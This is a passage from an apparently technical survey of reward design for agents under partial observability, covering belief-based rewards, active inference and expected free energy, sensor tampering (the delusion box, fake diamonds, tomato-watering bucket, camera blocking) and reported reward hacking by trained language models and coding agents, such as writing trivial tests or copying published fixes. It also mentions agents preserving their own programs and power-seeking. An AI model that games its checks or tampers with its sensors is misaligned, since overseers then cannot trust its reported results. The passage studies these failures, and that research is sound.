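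The equivalence assumes that the filter's model is correct. If the cleaning robot's model assumes its camera is 95 per cent accurate when it is really 60 per cent accurate, one report raises the robot's belief from 0.5 to 0.95, and a reward of max b(s) would be 0.95. Rewarding correct guesses, checked against the actual room, would yield only 0.60 on average. Rewarding correct guesses therefore penalises misplaced confidence, but only if someone can check the answers. A planner using the same faulty model would predict 0.95 for both rewards.

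### Becoming certain by changing the world

In the camera tests, the agent's actions did not affect how people moved. An agent that can influence the state can also become certain by making the state easier to predict. For example, a museum system that controls the doors could locate a visitor very reliably by locking them in a room.

The cleaning robot illustrates the problem if it has one more action, *Soil*, which always makes the room dirty. As before, the room starts clean with probability 0.5, and the reward comes after the action and the camera's report. The table includes another candidate, expected information gain, which is the entropy of the robot's predicted belief state after the action but before the report, minus the entropy it expects to remain after the report.

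| Action | Chance that the room is clean | Expected reward for best guess | Expected entropy after the report (nats) | Expected information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Wait | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Cover | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Soil | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.12 for Clean is the average entropy after the two possible reports, weighted by their probabilities. A "clean" report, with probability 0.86, leaves an entropy of 0.036 nats, and a "dirty" report, with probability 0.14, leaves 0.628. After Soil, the robot knows the state of the room without looking. Neither the reward for low entropy nor the reward for correct guesses depends on which state the robot is certain about, so both favour Soil over every other action.

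Information gain avoids this result, because a robot that has just soiled the room has nothing left to learn from the camera. However, it favours Wait over Clean, because cleaning makes the report more predictable. It can also reward an agent for creating uncertainty. If the room never changes, the information gains in a run add up to at most the initial entropy, 0.693 nats. If the robot had an action that made the room clean or dirty at random, it could gain another 0.49 nats at every step by repeating it.

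Adding a task reward helps if the penalty for uncertainty is small enough relative to it. Suppose the robot earns 1 for a clean room and loses w for each nat of remaining entropy. Clean then has an expected reward of 0.90 − 0.12w and Soil has 0, so Soil is the better choice once w exceeds about 7.6. A reward for certainty alone avoids this problem when the agent can observe the state but not affect it. Otherwise the designer must also specify which states are desirable, and by how much.

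### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, combines the two in a single quantity. It treats perception and action as approximate Bayesian inference and describes an agent's goal as a probability distribution in which preferred outcomes are more probable. The agent chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy, which one can write as

G = risk + ambiguity

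Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the outcomes the agent predicts are from those it prefers. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations once the hidden state is known. If the preferences P̃ are over observations, rearranging gives

G = −E[ln P̃(o)] − expected information gain

A designer can turn an observation-based reward into preferences by making P̃(o) proportional to exp(r(o)). Minimising G then maximises expected reward plus expected information gain.

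The preferences can also be over hidden states, and risk then compares predicted states with preferred ones. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives formulas for both and notes that a standard program for such agents uses preferences over outcomes. The choice matters in the room example. In the next table, the robot's preferences assign probability 0.9 to "clean" and 0.1 to "dirty", applied either to the camera's report or to the room itself. The robot has no preference about the lens.

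| Action | G, preferences over reports | G, preferences over the room |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Wait | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cover | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Soil | 2.19 | 2.50 |

Lower scores are better, so the robot covers the lens if its preferences are over reports and cleans if they are over the room. Cleaning gains 0.21 nats of information and covering gains none, but in the first case the certainty of a "clean" report outweighs this difference. In the second column, Cover still scores better than Wait because a covered camera always gives the same report, so its ambiguity is zero even though it gives the robot no information.

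In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) try to derive four common versions of G from one definition. They find a definition that yields all four, but nobody has justified it, and it allows only preferences over observations that are consistent with the agent's model of its sensors. For instance, with a clear lens, no mixture of clean and dirty rooms gives more than 95 per cent "clean" reports, so the definition rules out a preference for 99 per cent. A second definition has a justification but yields only two of the versions. Of those two, the one that separates risk from ambiguity measures risk over states.

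Preferences over observations and over states also have different practical drawbacks. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) write in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* that preferences over observations need only an example of what the sensors should show, but are hard to match when the observations are as detailed as camera images. Preferences over states require the designer to know the agent's model and the preferred states in advance. Many researchers instead reuse a reward function from reinforcement learning. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) comment in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that hardly any research addresses how designers should specify preferences. In their experiment, agents with intermediate goals navigated a grid best but learned less about how it worked.

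### How much reward is a nat worth?

A designer who adds information gain to a task reward usually has to choose its weight by trial and error. Cooper and Velasquez claim that active inference makes this unnecessary because expected free energy fixes the weight at 1. They prove that minimising expected free energy gives the same policy as solving a ρ-POMDP whose reward is the sum of the task reward and information gain. The proof involves little more than changing a sign, because they enter task rewards directly into the formula for expected free energy.

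This result applies only to undiscounted problems in which the agent makes observations that leave the hidden state unchanged, then ends the run with a decision, as in Tiger. A second result adds problems in which the agent also moves visibly between tests, such as a robot that checks rocks of fixed but unknown quality. Neither covers a biopsy, a drilling test or the pursuit of a moving animal. The restriction is necessary because Cooper and Velasquez measure information gain from the entropy *before* the action, which matches the information term in expected free energy only if the action doesn't change the state. In Soil, their measure gives 0.693 − 0 = 0.693 nats, while the information term is 0.

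Their most striking result comes from Tileworld, where an agent has to find a target hidden in one of 64 cells of an 8 × 8 grid. Each scan gives a reward of −1 and shows, with 80 per cent accuracy, which half of the grid contains the target. Choosing the right cell gives a reward of 10, and choosing a wrong one gives −50. With the same short search horizon, the agent with the information term found the target in 66.5 per cent of runs, compared with 2.5 per cent for an agent that used only the task reward.

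The problem here is the planner's short horizon, not the task reward. One scan raises the chance of choosing the right cell from 1/64 to 1.6/64, which adds 60 × 0.6/64 = 0.56 to the expected reward, but each scan also subtracts 1. Three scans add 2.9 and subtract 3, while four add 5.2 and subtract 4, so a planner must look four scans ahead to see that scanning is worthwhile. With an information gain bonus of 0.19 per scan, it only has to look three ahead. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* supports this reading with the general result that the information term partly makes up for a planner's failure to consider what it will learn later.

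The information term may do harm if the planner can already see far enough ahead. Cooper and Velasquez tested a problem with two states in which the agent earns 1 for a right decision, loses 1 for a wrong one and loses 0.1 for each observation. The agent with the information term made 5.55 observations on average and was right 97.1 per cent of the time. The planner without it made 3.22 and was right 90.5 per cent of the time, but earned more (0.49 compared with 0.39). When the penalty for errors is this small, the extra accuracy does not make up for the penalty on the extra observations.

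A weight of 1 is also far from optimal in general. In Cooper and Velasquez's sample of 100 random two-state problems, it came close to the best achievable reward in 9 per cent with one step of lookahead and 32 per cent with three. In Tileworld, a weight of 100 raised the success rate to 98.0 per cent, but the extra scans reduced the total reward.

The main objection to a fixed weight is that its effect depends on the units of the task reward. Multiplying every reward in an ordinary POMDP by ten multiplies every policy's expected total by ten, so the best policy stays the same. In Cooper and Velasquez's version, the task reward R grows but the information gain doesn't. The new objective, 10R plus information gain, ranks policies the same way as R plus a tenth of the information gain, so the weight has in effect fallen to 0.1.

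This can change what the agent does. Suppose the cleaning robot earns 1 for correctly reporting the state of the room, is already 97 per cent sure that the room is clean, and loses 0.05 each time it looks through its camera. Perfect knowledge would raise its expected reward by only 0.03, so under the task reward alone it should never look. But one look has an expected information gain of 0.073 nats, so with a weight of 1 on information the robot looks. Now suppose the designer expresses the same task in reward units a tenth the size and keeps the weight at 1. A correct report then earns 10 and each look subtracts 0.5. Perfect knowledge would add at most 0.3 in reward and 0.135 in information, which is less than 0.5 in total, so the robot no longer looks.

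Cooper and Velasquez argue that measuring both terms in nats determines the weight. That would be right if the rewards were logarithms of preference probabilities, because the designer would then set their scale by choosing how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another. Preferring "clean" with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9 raises the difference in reward between the two reports from 2.2 to 4.6. But Cooper and Velasquez use the rewards as given, explicitly to avoid calibrating preferences, so nothing connects their units to nats. They found similar results for weights between 0.5 and 2, but rescaling the rewards by a factor of ten would be equivalent to changing the weight by more than that range covers. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) depends on the same scale. It proves that an active inference agent with sufficient lookahead maximises reward in the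 limit where its preferences become infinitely sharp, which makes the information term negligible by comparison.

The designer therefore still has to decide how much task reward a given amount of certainty is worth. Rewards for guesses make that decision easier to state, because the designer can set the reward for a correct guess in the same units as the penalty for looking. Multiplying all rewards and penalties by ten then leaves the best policy unchanged, because the reward for guessing is multiplied too.

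## What does rewarding observations encourage an agent to do?

An observation-based reward is the easiest kind to compute because it needs only the current sensor reading. It does not depend on how the reading came about, so the best policy produces high-scoring readings in whatever way takes the least effort. The cleaning robot, which received a reward of 1 for every report of "clean", did this by covering its lens. Grading the readings more carefully than this simple reward did does not remove the problem.

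### One image, many states

Suppose a wise judge with good values scores every image from an agent's camera and can study each one for as long as necessary. Even this judge cannot say how good a completely black image is, because the agent might be in an empty cupboard or in a building full of smoke. An image of injured people might show a disaster or a film set, or be a skilful forgery. Each image is compatible with both good and bad states, and a score based only on the image must be the same for all of them.

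A more practical case is a robot meant to gather the blue blocks in a room into one corner. The designer rewards it for the amount of blue in its camera image. This may work if the robot can only lift and carry blocks. If it also has a brush and blue paint, it can get more reward by painting the wall.

The designer might then reward only images that show the right number of blue blocks against a white wall. But the robot can paint some red blocks that are already in the corner, and the finished image may look the same. If it does, any reward based on single images gives the real and painted blue blocks the same value, so the quicker method earns more. Suppose the right image earns 1 per step from the moment it first appears, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If carrying the blue blocks takes 20 steps and painting takes 5, carrying earns a total of 0.9²⁰/0.1 ≈ 1.2 and painting earns 0.9⁵/0.1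 ≈ 5.9.

Scoring each image by the average value of the states that might have produced it doesn't help either, because that average depends on the agent's behaviour. As long as the robot only carries blocks, nearly every image of a full corner shows real blue blocks, so such an image gets a high score. A robot that maximises this score will start painting, and the same image will then show painted blocks.

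Whether an observation-based reward is a good one therefore depends on the environment as well as on the reward function. The designer has to work out everything the agent could do and check that no other way of producing the rewarded images is better. A state-based reward for the number of originally blue blocks in the corner does not have this weakness. Giving the robot a brush adds new outcomes, but the reward still ranks them correctly. (The designer still needs some way to describe and measure that state.)

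This argument broadens an older concern called wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. An agent that paints a block does not tamper with the camera or the reward program, so securing them would not stop it. The agent only has to be capable enough to find a plan the designer did not foresee.

The argument weakens as the reward function receives more information. More detailed images leave fewer states that look alike, and a sharp enough camera might show the brush marks. Computing the reward from the last few images offers limited help, because the robot can finish painting before the first of those images is taken. If the reward function receives the entire state and the action, a suitable reward always exists, since the designer can reward the desired action in each state. The designer still has to find that reward, and a robot that sees everything will still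 paint the wall if its reward counts blue pixels. The argument also does not apply to rewards computed from whole histories or from the agent's own model of the room, though these have other problems.

### The delusion box

Paint is one of many unforeseen tools. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider the extreme case of a device, the delusion box, that can turn any observation into any other. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first, the program passes every observation through unchanged.

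Ring and Orseau's agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could do this calculation. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to assign some probability P to its environment containing a delusion box, and they ask how large P must be before a reward-seeking agent uses the box.

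Let the largest possible total reward be 1, and let r̄ be the total that the agent expects from honest work if there is a box. If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it can set its reward to the maximum from then on, so

value of using the box > P · 1

If it does not use the box, it earns r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so

value of honest work < P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1

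The agent certainly uses the box once the first bound exceeds the second. This happens when P > P · r̄ + 1 − P, which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The agent must be surer before it uses the box when honest work earns more reward. With r̄ = 0.8, it uses the box by the time P reaches 1/1.2 = 0.83, and with r̄ = 0.5, it does so by the time P reaches 0.67.

These bounds are for the case most favourable to honest work, where it earns the full 1 if there is no box and a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing. In other cases, the threshold can be much lower. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt loses only a tenth of that. Trying the box is then worth P + 0.72(1 − P), which exceeds 0.8 once P is above 0.29.

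Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what they maximise:

- The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward as one part of each observation. It programs the box to replace that part with 1, and can leave the rest of the observation intact.
- The goal-seeking agent earns 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and this value halves with each step it takes. Suppose three fake observations would satisfy the goal, while reaching it honestly takes ten steps. The box is then worth at least P/2³ and honest work 1/2¹⁰, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/2⁷, or 0.8 per cent.
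- The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 each time it predicts its next observation correctly. It programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Observations that it has written itself teach it nothing about the world behind the box, so it does not use the box consistently.

The goal-seeking agent has the problem even without a separate reward signal. Its goal is part of its program, but the program tests for the goal in the observations, so the agent can pass the test by faking them.

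Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems with full proofs. For the knowledge-seeking agent, the argument covers a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. The results describe what each goal favours when the agent can plan without limit, not how soon a real system would discover such a device.

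An agent that has faked its reward may still have reason to act on the world. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can collect the maximum reward as long as its program remains intact. They argue that in a simplified case its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its own program.

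### Fake diamonds

Most real opportunities for tampering are more limited than a delusion box, but Everitt and colleagues' definition of sensor tampering covers them. A reward function relies on a relation between its input and the features of the world that matter for the task. Some changes in this relation are harmless, as when a robot turns its head and the camera shows a different part of the room. An agent tampers when it changes the relation beyond the range the designer intended. The blue paint is a borderline case under this definition, because the camera still records colours correctly but blue no longer indicates the blocks the designer meant.

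To model this, Everitt and colleagues write the observation as

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state at step t and Θₜ describes how the relevant features of the world appear to the sensor. The agent's actions can change Θₜ as well as Sₜ.

In one example, the partially observable rocks-and-diamonds world has two special tiles. Visiting one puts a fake diamond in the agent's view, like a small picture taped to part of a camera lens, and visiting the other puts in a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent. The view holds up to four, one for each visible tile, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The reward program counts fakes as well as real objects, so the agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

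Their illustration contains one real diamond, so honest work can earn a reward of at most 1 per step. If all four tiles in view belong to the goal area, the fakes earn 4 per step. Collecting them takes time, so whether tampering earns more in total depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the agent can put the real diamond in place in 2 steps but needs 12 to collect the fakes and reach the goal area. After n steps, it has earned n − 2 by honest work or 4(n − 12) by tampering. Tampering therefore earns more in total only if the agent plans at least 16 steps ahead.

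Everitt and colleagues' Claim 6 is that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the input to its reward function. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it receives. They derive such goals from a diagram of cause and effect, in which an action can affect Θ, which affects the observation, which affects the reward. The word "may" is necessary because an arrow in the diagram shows only that one thing could influence another. The goal therefore requires such a path, but the path does not prove that the agent has the goal. In the fake diamonds example, the agent does have it.

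### When the agent needs the same sensor

In this example, the agent and the reward program use the same observation. Every fake diamond therefore hides something the agent might need to see, which gives the agent a reason to keep its view clear. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears if the reward program has its own sensor, so the overall incentive to tamper is stronger.

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 0.8 per step because the ceiling camera shows 80 per cent of the shelves in order. It can hide half of the remaining mess by smearing the lens. If it steers with a separate laser scanner, it still works as well as before, and its reward rises to 0.9. If it steers with the ceiling camera, the smear makes it misplace things. Once only 50 per cent of the shelves are in order, with half of the mess hidden, its reward is 0.75, so it earns more by leaving the lens alone.

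A shared sensor deters tampering only if the agent would still have rewards to earn by seeing clearly afterwards. If the robot can replace the camera's view with a picture of perfect shelves, it receives a reward of 1 per step and no longer needs what the camera would have shown. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves in this way. Sharing the sensor also gives no protection if the agent can alter only the reward part of an observation.

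### Watering tomatoes

In an early experiment, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested whether learning programs would find this kind of shortcut by trial and error. It used small grid environments, each with a reward that the agent receives and a hidden score for what the designer wants. In one, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and every plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at each step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered, and the hidden score is the number that are watered. The grid also contains a bucket, and an agent standing in its cell sees every plant as watered.

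An agent inside the bucket earns more reward than even one that waters the plants very well, because the plants keep drying out. If an agent needs 20 steps to visit every plant, on average about 76 per cent of them are watered at any time, but from inside the bucket all of them appear watered.

Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent programs, A2C and Rainbow, for one million steps per run. They repeated this with 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both learned to earn a high reward by altering their observations but scored badly on the hidden measure.

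Leike and colleagues concede that the test may look unfair. From the rewards alone, the agent cannot tell a bucket that hides dry plants from a sprinkler that waters all of them at once. It would have to learn the difference from another source, such as knowledge of what buckets do or what gardeners want.

Language models start with some of that knowledge. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text version of the same environment and ran each one 100 times, with at most 50 steps per run. The models received no training on the task.

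| Model | Reward for plants that look watered | Hidden score for watered plants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the bucket. But the prompts contained only the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, with no mention of tomatoes, a goal or a reward. A model that entered the bucket while exploring would produce the same gap. None of the four models came near the 55 available to an agent that stays in the bucket, which suggests that they were not pursuing the reward. The experiment shows that the two measures can diverge for a capable model, but it is weak evidence about what rewarding observations encourages.

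### Passing tests without solving the problem

Better evidence comes from models trained using a visible sign of success. In programming, that sign is usually a set of tests, which act as a sensor for whether the program works. Each test runs the program on some input and compares the result with the right answer.

In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) let a model help build this sensor. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on simple programming problems in two steps. First, Gemini wrote ten test cases, and a second language model scored them from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. Gemini then wrote a program, which earned up to 1 depending on the share of those tests it passed. Small penalties discouraged missing tests and long programs. The researchers also ran each program on high-quality tests that were not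 used in training.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model came to earn high rewards while its programs did badly on the separate tests. It had learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, for example by choosing inputs that all had the same right answer. A program that always returns that answer passes every such test, so the tests could no longer distinguish it from a working program. This pattern appeared in the average over ten training runs.

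Farquhar and colleagues trained a second group of models with the same rewards but let the reward for each step influence only that step. Writing easy tests then brought no benefit, because the reward comes at a later step, when the program passes them. These models earned less reward in training but did better on the separate tests. The comparison is good evidence that the reward for passing caused the easy tests. It provides little evidence of how common the problem is, because they designed the task to bring it out. They also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so that training would have something to improve, and they suspect that this affected what it learned.

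They also used a grid world, Camera Dropbox, in which the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. The intended behaviour is to push in one box, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two, and the second box offsets 100 steps of penalties. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports final figures for a version limited to 50 steps, using data that Google DeepMind released. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes in 91.5 per cent of cases, and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. As with the fake diamonds, planning further ahead made tampering more likely.

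By 2026, developers were reporting a related problem in coding agents, language models that repair real software over many steps. The reward usually comes from running tests on the repaired program, and many of the bugs used in training already have published repairs. Three reports on training such agents, *Maco-RL* (2026), *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), all describe agents that found the existing repair in the project's records or online and used it to pass the tests.

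This differs from covering a lens, because the tests are right and the program works. But the tests do not show whether the agent worked out the repair or copied it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that such rewards evaluate only the final state of the software. Even a perfect state-based reward for working software would therefore be the same either way. This doesn't matter to a designer who only wants this bug fixed, but it does matter to one who wants an agent that can fix new bugs.

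*The Verification Horizon* also reports that a model called Qwen-Turbo searched the project's history in 21.11 per cent of attempts at its training tasks and looked for an outside fix in 7.03 per cent. Those attempts succeeded 56.55 and 61.69 per cent of the time respectively, compared with a baseline of 59.99 per cent. The model therefore searched for the answer much more often than it gained from doing so, unless it searched mainly on hard problems, in which case the comparison hides some of the gain. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, did find such attempts concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui also tested leading models in an environment that contained no answer to find, and nearly all of them still looked for one. Gui attributes this to training in environments where the answer was available. That explanation fits the results, but it is inferred from the behaviour of trained models.

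Comparisons of models before and after training address the cause more directly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning, on identical tasks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that calls the result suggestive, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models trained on number puzzles could pass the visible test without a correct solution. On a separate set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B's rate of such exploits was 3 per cent after it had learned from examples and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning.

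Trained agents do not always find the shortcut, however. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models learned to exploit a weak checker very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for ways to do so. In the training run shown there, the gap between the scores from a weak and a secure checker grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Training can reinforce a shortcut only after the policy has tried it and received the reward, whereas a planner with an accurate model can find the shortcut without trying it first.

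It is also unclear whether reward hacking is becoming more or less common. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less exploitation among Anthropic's newer reasoning models, but could not rule out that the exploitation had moved to harder tasks. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) concludes from more recent evidence that models increasingly cheat on tests. *EvalSafetyGap* advises against combining such findings into a single rate, because rewriting a test, copying an answer and satisfying a mistaken judge are different behaviours.

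### When rewarding observations is enough

Many systems use observation-based rewards without trouble. Noise-cancelling headphones, for example, can adjust themselves to minimise the sound that a microphone near the ear picks up. This works because the aim is quiet at the ear, the microphone measures that well, and the headphones cannot muffle the microphone. When a designer only wants an agent to get a high score in an arcade game, the score on the screen is the goal itself.

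A reward over observations is adequate if three conditions hold. First, the sensors must be fixed, meaning that a given state always produces the same distribution of readings. Dust settling on a lens breaks this condition even though the agent did nothing. Second, the readings must be informative enough that the states the designer wants have the highest expected reward. Third, the agent must have no action that changes how the readings relate to the world, or at least none that earns more reward than doing the task.

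Tests can meet the second condition if the agent does not see or write them. *X-Coder* (2026) reports on a model trained to solve programming-contest problems. In 60 of 700 attempts, the model used a shortcut, usually by writing memorised sample answers into the program. Of those 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general solution. Copied answers are correct only for the samples, so a reward based on the hidden tests would give the shortcut almost nothing.

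The third condition is harder to check because it depends on everything the agent can do. A reward that worked for a robot without a paintbrush can fail when the robot gets one, and a more capable agent may find a use for tools that were already available. Developers of coding agents try to restore the condition by removing shortcuts. *Maco-RL* deleted the parts of the project history that exposed repairs, removed spare copies of the code, and protected the test files from changes. *MiMo-V2.6* kept only the project history from before the task, but its developers later found many other shortcuts that they had not seen in training and that the clean-up did not cover.

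## Does rewarding histories or beliefs stop an agent from deceiving its own sensors?

A picture of a clean room placed over the lens produces the same image as a room that is actually clean. The agent's history distinguishes the two cases because it includes the action that put the picture there. The belief state also distinguishes them if the filter's model includes the effect of the picture. Rewarding histories or beliefs can therefore remove the gain from covering the lens, but only by using knowledge that an observation-based reward does not need.

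### The same report after different actions

The cleaning robot shows how much the record of actions adds. After one step it can have any of five histories:

| Action | Camera's report | Probability of this report | Probability that the room is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "clean" | 0.86 | 0.994 |
| Clean | "dirty" | 0.14 | 0.321 |
| Wait | "clean" | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Wait | "dirty" | 0.50 | 0.05 |
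| Cover | "clean" | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A history-based reward can give the report "clean" a different value after each action. If the designer uses the last column as the reward, every action has the same expected reward as under the state-based reward.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, apply this construction to goals in general. They convert the designer's utility for each sequence of hidden states into a utility for each history by taking the expected value given that history. They measure an agent's misalignment as the gap between this converted utility and the one the agent maximises, averaged over the histories the agent produces. The conversion uses the environment's true probabilities. To fill in the last row of the table, for instance, the designer has to know that a covered camera always reports "clean".

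Including actions in the rewarded history matters more than making the history longer. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent checks its entire sequence of observations to decide whether it has reached its goal, but it still uses the delusion box, because a faked sequence can be identical to a real one.

### Evaluating the future directly

Daniel Dewey proposed agents with history-based goals in 2011 and called them observation-utility maximisers. Such an agent has a utility function U over complete histories. After history h, it values an action a at

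Σ Pr(h′ | h, a) U(h′), summed over all the complete histories h′ that could follow

and takes the action with the highest value.

The proposal also changes how the agent uses the function. A standard reinforcement-learning agent predicts its reward program's output. If it can replace the program with one that always returns the maximum, it predicts a long run of maximum rewards and has reason to make the replacement. An observation-utility maximiser applies its present U to every predicted future, including those in which somebody has rewritten the program, so the rewriting gains nothing.

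This protects the function but not its input. If U counts the reports of "clean" in a history, the agent will cover its lens, because its present U gives that future a high value. Only the values that U assigns to histories can protect against false readings. The designer needs both precautions, because a history-based reward does not by itself stop an agent from replacing the reward program. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the old program cannot reduce the agent's reward once a new one is running.

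### Rewarding a policy that is known to work

Everitt and colleagues claim (Claim 7) that if a deterministic policy reliably performs the task, some history-based reward avoids sensor tampering. To construct this reward, let π be such a policy. At each step, the agent receives 1 if every action so far is the one π would have chosen at that point, and 0 otherwise. The reward program can check this because the history contains each action and everything the agent had observed before it. An agent that follows π receives 1 at every step, but one that departs from π receives 0 from that step onward, so covering the lens brings no reward unless π would cover it too.

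The check works only if the policy is deterministic. If π chose between two actions by tossing a coin, either action would be consistent with it, and we could never prove from a history of such choices that the agent had used the right probabilities.

In the fake-diamond version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, the reward built this way requires the agent to step up, step right and then stop. The claim therefore gives little practical help, because a designer who can write this reward already has the policy. As Everitt and colleagues say, it would usually be easier to run that policy directly. Even for the cleaning robot, which has only two possible reports, a ten-step policy must specify an action for 1,023 situations. The agent also can't benefit from abilities the designer lacks, because a faster way to clean the room than the designer's earns 0.

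Designers want to reward a finished task and leave the method to the agent. To do this using the history, they need a rule for working out whether the room is clean, whatever the agent has done to its sensors. A reward given when the latest report is "clean" and the robot has never used Cover would work for this robot, but it would fail for one that could also smear the lens or hang the picture on the opposite wall.

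The claim's condition can also fail. In a random or unknown environment, a reliable policy generally needs observations that carry some information about the task. A robot with no working sensor cannot find and remove a stain whose position varies, so there is no reliable policy that a history-based reward could encode.

### AIXI with a goal over histories

In its standard form, AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Ring and Orseau based theirs, maximises a discounted sum of rewards that the environment supplies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace that sum with a utility function over whole histories, so the environment need not supply rewards. They do this partly for safety. They say an AIXI driven by external rewards would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose, and they suggest that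 a user-specified goal may be preferable.

They show that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Without continuity, a best policy may not exist. In their example, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and an agent that first takes a certain action at step t earns 1 − 1/t. Acting at step 10 earns 0.90 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

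A utility over histories also needs a rule for histories that end early, because some of the hypotheses AIXI considers stop making predictions at some point. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a choice between a safe action, which earns 1 per step, and a risky action, which earns 2 but has a 50 per cent chance at each step of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 1/2ᵗ. If the end of the interaction is treated as the agent's death, with no reward afterwards, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3.

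Wyeth and Hutter instead treat the missing predictions as ignorance about what happens next and assume the worst continuation that the range of rewards allows. In this example the lowest possible reward is 1 per step, so the risky action is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice. The better action therefore depends on what the designer assumes about broken histories, even when the utility for unbroken ones stays the same.

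This generalisation allows goals that discourage tampering but does not guarantee them. A discounted count of "clean" reports is also a continuous utility over histories, and an agent that maximises it still covers its lens.

### Computing utility from a learned model

With a belief-based reward, the designer does not have to write a rule for every history. Hibbard (2012) proposed one in *Model-based Utility Functions* as a remedy for the delusion box. His agents have to learn what the world is like, so he defined utility in two steps.

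First, the agent infers a model from its history h. Among all the programs q that might describe its environment, it selects the one with the highest value of

P(h | q) ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q assigns to the observations in h, given the agent's actions. The prior ρ(q) = 2^(−|q|) favours short programs, halving with each extra bit of the program's length |q|. q₀ denotes the selected program.

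Second, the agent averages utility over the sequences of internal states, z, that q₀ might have gone through:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) u(h, z), summed over all z

Suppose that utility depends only on the latest hidden state s, and write it R(s). All the sequences that end in s then have the same utility, so one can add their probabilities together. The total is the probability of s given the history, according to q₀, which is the belief b(s) of a filter that uses q₀ as its model. The formula becomes

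u(h) = Σₛ b(s) R(s)

Hibbard's utility is therefore a linear belief-based reward, or expected state reward, computed with a learned model instead of a given one.

In the simpler of his two examples, a hidden variable is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. At each step the agent predicts the next value and earns 1 if it is right. Its sensor shows the variable, but the agent can switch on a delusion box and choose the reading itself.

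With the box off, the agent can predict correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the step with the random draw. Its average reward is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box always on, it has to guess at every step and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. An observation-based reward would compare the prediction with the sensor reading, so the agent could set each reading to match its prediction and earn a reward of 1 at every step.

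The agent has to discover for itself that the variable and the reading are different. Hibbard gives it a training period for this, when it tries out its actions to learn a model before pursuing its final goal. If it switches the box on for a step or two and then off again, the earlier reading returns. Something other than the reading must have stored that value, so an accurate model needs a separate hidden variable.

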